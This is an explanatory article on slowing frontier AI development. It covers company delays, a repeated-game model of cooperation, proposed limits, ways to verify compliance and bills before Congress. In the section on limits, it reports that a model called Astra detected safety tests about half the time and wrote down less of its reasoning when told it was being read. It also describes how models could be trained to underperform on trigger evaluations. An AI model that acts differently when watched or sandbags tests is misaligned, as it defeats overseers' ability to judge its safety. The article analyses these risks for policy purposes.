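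When more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers called for a slower pace in July, critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics also called them naive about China and asked why companies that could stop their own work wanted Washington to stop it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, saying it was spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups.

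Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller ones struggle to follow, and a freeze could protect whoever is ahead. But a company that delays its own model while rivals continue gives them a chance to catch up. The delays therefore count against the view that the companies want only to protect their position. They don't disprove it, since a six-week delay might be worthwhile if it made a call for regulation more believable. A company that stops alone can't halt other companies' work, which is what the employees were asking the government to help with.

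### Would other people have chosen differently?

People in similar positions made different choices. OpenAI stopped after a breach, and Anthropic postponed pretraining without having had one. Google's chief executive, who faced many of the same customers and competitors, announced no comparable delay. These differences would be hard to explain if competition fully determined each company's speed.

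However, the companies were in different positions. Anthropic had just raised about $80 billion and had the highest-scoring public model, so it could wait more easily than a struggling rival. It was also under pressure to slow down. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Another chief executive might have postponed the run for the same reasons.

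Some people would have gone much slower. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has opposed it, while Mowshowitz and the software developer Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Someone with Häggström's views in Amodei's job would presumably have cancelled the run. Investors, staff and customers would have made that much harder than a six-week delay, but the founders control most of the votes, so shareholders couldn't simply have forbidden it.

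### Would the same people go slower if rivals did?

The gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company does is the best evidence on this question. He wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, but his own company will wait 14 days. Taken at face value, this means competition removes about four-fifths of the delay he thinks is right.

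This comparison is only a rough measure. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and might want to try a short one first even without rivals. The two rules also cover different models, since Anthropic's applies to every model that advances the frontier and the proposed law applies only to those with significantly greater capabilities. Amodei also risks little by recommending a long wait that Congress may never impose.

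OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This implies that they would do more with that assurance, but they didn't say how much more.

Amodei hasn't said how far he would go either. Mowshowitz wants him to answer Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. He suspects Amodei would still say no, because Amodei also believes in AI's benefits and thinks it can be built safely. If so, competition explains why Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 90, but Amodei would not want to stop even without it.

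### One company and the whole field

A leading company can evidently delay a model by several weeks, or scrap one, and remain near the front. Nobody has yet tested whether it could delay one for a year and stay there. The companies chose delays short enough to survive, so these cases provide little evidence about longer ones.

These delays also didn't visibly slow the field. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had pushed the top score on Epoch's index above its earlier trend. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run couldn't have affected that score, because the model wouldn't have been ready for months. Any effect of the postponement will come in 2027, and a six-week delay is too short for the index to detect.

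A company's delay may also set the field back less than it sets back the company, because the frontier advances whenever any company improves on the best model. Suppose Anthropic would have finished a new model on 1 March and OpenAI an equally good one on 22 March. If Anthropic delays its model by six weeks, the frontier advances only three weeks late. It would advance the full six weeks late only if OpenAI delayed its model too.

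## What it would take to slow down together

An agreement could make every developer near the frontier slow down at the same time, so that none fell behind by doing so. That would remove much of the competitive pressure and let the parties decide how fast to go. But they would have to agree on a limit, detect and penalize violations, and include enough of the developers who could otherwise take the lead.

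### How soon cheating comes to light

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two developers got 3 each if both slowed down and 2 each if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and its rival got 1. Both raced, because each decided only once. If they face the same choice every month, a developer that races now can lose its rival's cooperation later.

Suppose each developer slows down until it discovers that the other has raced, and that from then on both race for good. A cheater that stays hidden for *k* months gets 4 instead of 3 in each of them. After that it gets 2 instead of 3 every month. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. The gain from cheating is then worth (1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ), and the later loss is worth δ^*k*/(1 − δ). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating when δ^*k* is 0.5 or more, which means

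δ ≥ 0.5^(1/*k*).

| Months before cheating comes to light | Lowest weight on next month at which slowing holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Developers have to be more patient when cheating takes longer to detect. Their patience depends partly on how long they expect the race to last. A developer that sees a 20 per cent chance each month of somebody winning outright, after which nothing else matters, can value next month at most 0.8 times as much as this month. For that developer, the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within three months. People who expect recursive self-improvement soon are often the most eager for an agreement, but that expectation also makes an agreement harder to keep.

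Large enough penalties can make up for slow detection. With a weight of 0.7, a fine worth 0.14 times the cheater's monthly gain is enough to deter cheating if detection takes two months. If detection takes four months, the fine has to be worth about 7.2 times that gain. Detection doesn't have to be certain either. If inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheater every month, the slowdown holds when that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the weight. With a weight of 0.9, this is only 11 per cent a month.

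The calculation assumes that the honest developer can still respond once it discovers the cheating. If a few months of secret racing gave the cheater a lead that nobody could close, the threat to start racing again would not deter it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a similar repeated game among AI companies. It suggests that the companies could reduce risk step by step once they all trusted the same outside assessments, but warns that a single defector could restart the race.

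### What the proposals would limit

In *Pacing the Frontier*, their July statement, the employees asked for tools to control the pace but set no limit. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signatories, from every American frontier company.

The statement didn't specify a limit, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, whose reading of the statement compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another commenter he quotes had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

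More specific proposals came from Amodei, from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and from the AI Futures Project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, had published a draft treaty in November 2025.

| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Enforcer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nothing yet | None | None | Others still have to choose a limit |
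| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve the next one | A significantly more capable frontier model | A government agency | Companies could advance in small steps |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training and deployment | Capability that outruns safety measures | A government agency | Companies could game the tests |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Successive levels of capability | Not named | No penalty |
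| AI Futures Project's compute shares | Computing power for capabilities research | Adoption of the rule | Auditors inside each company | Slows early progress more than later, riskier progress |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Size of training runs | A fixed amount of computation | A coalition led by the United States and China | Better algorithms |
| Conditional pledge | Whatever the parties choose | Enough rivals sign | The parties, or a court | One party can hold out |

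Amodei's proposals shifted during the year from regulating the release of AI models to regulating their development. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's release. But a company could still use a blocked model internally to build a better one.

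His November principles cover that case too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out as follows:

1. Companies would assess risks before release, and also when they start training a frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
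3. Each company would have to take on embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities, but he preferred capability thresholds set by an agency, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

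Whether the waiting period applies depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. Suppose the law set the threshold at 5 points on Epoch's index. A company could train five models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and advance 20 points without waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer lag than Anthropic's 14-day wait, allowing companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. Both rules would matter most if AI was speeding up research quickly, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast could accept the nine-month rule, expecting to lose little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI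 thinks Amodei's waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, has the opposite worry. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to rules that treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous. A waiting period would force officials to decide which uses count as improving the next model.

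The AI Futures Project's proposed limits on how companies use their computing power would avoid some of these judgments. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would also have to publish nearly all the safety work. An auditor then wouldn't need to decide whether an experiment was about safety, because a company that used its safety share for capabilities research would be using its own computing power to produce results that it had to share with its rivals.

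Even so, fixed shares slow development mostly at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project calculates that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI can help with safety research.

### How inspectors could check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. As of early December, six METR researchers had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). They can ask staff what a training run is for, which satellite images can't show. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* goes further and suggests that an outside party should approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. This would also assure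 each company that the others were behaving responsibly.

That assurance depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell outsiders. Ball notes that Anthropic removed so much from METR's public report on the company's research speed that sceptics complained they couldn't judge the evidence. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have the same problem. Evaluators could publish only whether a company kept to the limit, but others would then have to trust the evaluators completely.

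Checking how a company uses its computing power is hard because companies can disguise research as ordinary business. A company could have a customer generate training data and sell it back, or train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. It thinks interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough within one country if the penalties were harsh.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI training. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, ask for the record of the training that produced each fingerprint, and rerun part of it to see whether the results matched. If a developer used 5 per cent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who examined 60 chips would have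 a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in that run. But they would need to know where all the chips were, and to trust that nobody had tampered with the records.

Cryptography could protect trade secrets during such checks. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that a statement about its computations is true without revealing anything else about them. Some chips can also run a program in a sealed area and certify which program ran. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would struggle to defeat these methods without physically altering their data centres.

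A government could alter its data centres, so an agreement between states would need further checks. Inspectors could detect training by attaching devices to the cables between chips, because training a large model moves far more data between machines than answering users' questions does. Engineers could also restrict those connections so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways for states to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that many of the tools didn't exist yet or still needed serious testing.

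Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, citing treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reported. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Inspectors at a factory gate can count missiles as they leave, but anyone can copy a trained model onto a few disks. Most proposals start with the data centres that train models, because they are much harder to hide.

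### Limits that weaken or mislead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took. It would also require monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most leading developers used in 2023. At a realistic speed, 16 of those chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be much use for a secret run.

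A fixed cap on computing power would still allow more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run at the cap would achieve as much after two years as a run eight times larger would have at the start, and after four years as much as one 64 times larger. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to halve the cap about every eight months.

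They might not need to cut it quite so fast, because a cap would leave researchers with less computing power to test new algorithms. The draft treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, but this would be difficult to enforce because a good idea may need only a few people and a small computer.

A limit on capability itself would take better algorithms into account automatically, but the parties would need a measure they all trusted. Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. A model predicts a text one piece at a time. If it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

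exp[−(1/*n*)(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)].

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely pieces, so a lower perplexity is better.

UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability. One splits it into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. The other splits it into 150 pieces and has a perplexity of 4.6, though it predicts the passage no better. Companies could solve this by averaging over characters instead of pieces.

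Correcting for what perplexity leaves out would be harder. Perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, whereas much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at programming but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.

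A company could game those evaluations too, by training a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the same tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by searching the company's records. Written reports may be easier to manipulate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

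OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests in which OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict rule on monitorability might have stopped that release, but OpenAI hasn't said who would apply one.

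### Who has to join

The longer a slowdown lasts, the more parties it needs. American developers overtake one another within weeks, so even a delay of a month or two would have to include all the leading developers. In a longer slowdown, openly released models become a problem, because the best of them are only about four months behind the best closed models.

The makers of open models would probably need longer than four months to catch up, since they too learn from the leaders. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they might not cover these makers until the gap had nearly closed. And once anyone can download a model, no agency can make every user wait 90 days before using it in AI research, so a limit on open models would have to take effect before their release.

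The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a longer slowdown would need China's participation. It thinks an agreement between the two countries could extend the slowdown by years, and potentially decades.

Amodei has described four levels of cooperation with authoritarian states, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. The easiest is a ban on clearly dangerous uses, followed by joint tests before release and then a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The hardest is a general slowdown or pause, which he thinks is unlikely soon because the parties couldn't verify it well enough. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares the speed limit to the treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the 1970s and considers it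 barely possible.

Chinese suspicion is another obstacle. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, so the charge isn't baseless. The dialogue between the American and Chinese governments doesn't cover the pace of AI development.

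A conditional pledge, which binds a party only if its rivals also sign, could get around some of this distrust. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, signing never leaves A worse off if somebody can enforce the pledge. A gets 3 if B signs too. If B doesn't sign, the pledge isn't in force, both race, and A gets 2, which is also what A gets if it refuses to sign, whatever B does. In the assurance game, A had to be two-thirds sure that B would slow down before doing so itself, but it can sign an enforceable conditional pledge without any such confidence.

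Whether and when an agreement takes effect can depend on who must join first. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it still isn't in force because some of them haven't. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting gases, and it took effect in under 18 months. A pledge to slow AI development could similarly start once developers with most of the world's computing power had signed, though those who stayed out could undermine it.

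AI companies have made few such pledges. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified. A clause in its 2025 safety framework does the opposite, letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival does. Amodei could come close to making a conditional pledge by answering Alexander's question about a pause that everyone joined. Anthropic would give up nothing by answering unless the others joined, and they would learn whether it was willing to pause with them.

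### Competition law and the power to say no

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay of new models could look like such an agreement. Infobae reports that rival companies would need an exemption from the US government before they could discuss limits, the second step of Amodei's September plan. The prohibition has a good purpose, since companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their lead or keep prices high.

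A law that sets the limit directly avoids the problem, because the companies then obey a rule instead of making a deal. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against such charges when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, as some did to share out medical supplies during the covid pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but also prefers legislation because he argues that a single company backing out of a voluntary promise could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

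Legislation gives officials the power to stop a company's work, and they could misuse it. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei had partly answered the first objection in June, when he proposed limiting the government's power to four dangers and protecting companies from political favouritism, but he didn't explain how that protection would work.

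Simple rules leave less room for abuse. If every company must spend the same share of its computing power on customers, a government can't easily use the rule to punish one it dislikes, and a bribed inspector has to ignore plain numbers. The AI Futures Project would still prefer a cap on each company's estimated risk of causing a permanent AI takeover, if officials could run it competently, because it would slow companies only when that made people safer. But such a cap would depend entirely on the assessors' judgment.

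Its illustrative cap on risk is roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which gives a combined risk of 40 per cent after 17 months. If slower development stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. To keep the total risk the same, the monthly limit would have to become stricter as development slowed.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers. Common Dreams quotes their warning that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They fear a regulator that approves models too easily, the opposite of Le Pogam's objection. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks regulatory capture is less likely with AI, because capture usually takes years and happens mostly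 out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and are wary of the companies.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people's intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The bill would limit the pace of development more directly than anything Amodei proposes. But models already surpass people at some tasks and not at others, so officials would need a precise test for when a system counts as surpassing people.

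A very different draft, which Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, leaked in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. One of the lobbyists later promised to revise it. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in his November essay, where he says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what the company wants. To test this, he suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

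Amodei has also endorsed three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but inspectors enforcing a limit on training would also need to know where the chips are.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that lawmakers expect to take up AI regulation again when a new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Punto Informatico, a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority, but President Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a limit on pace that he vetoed would need many Republican votes as well.
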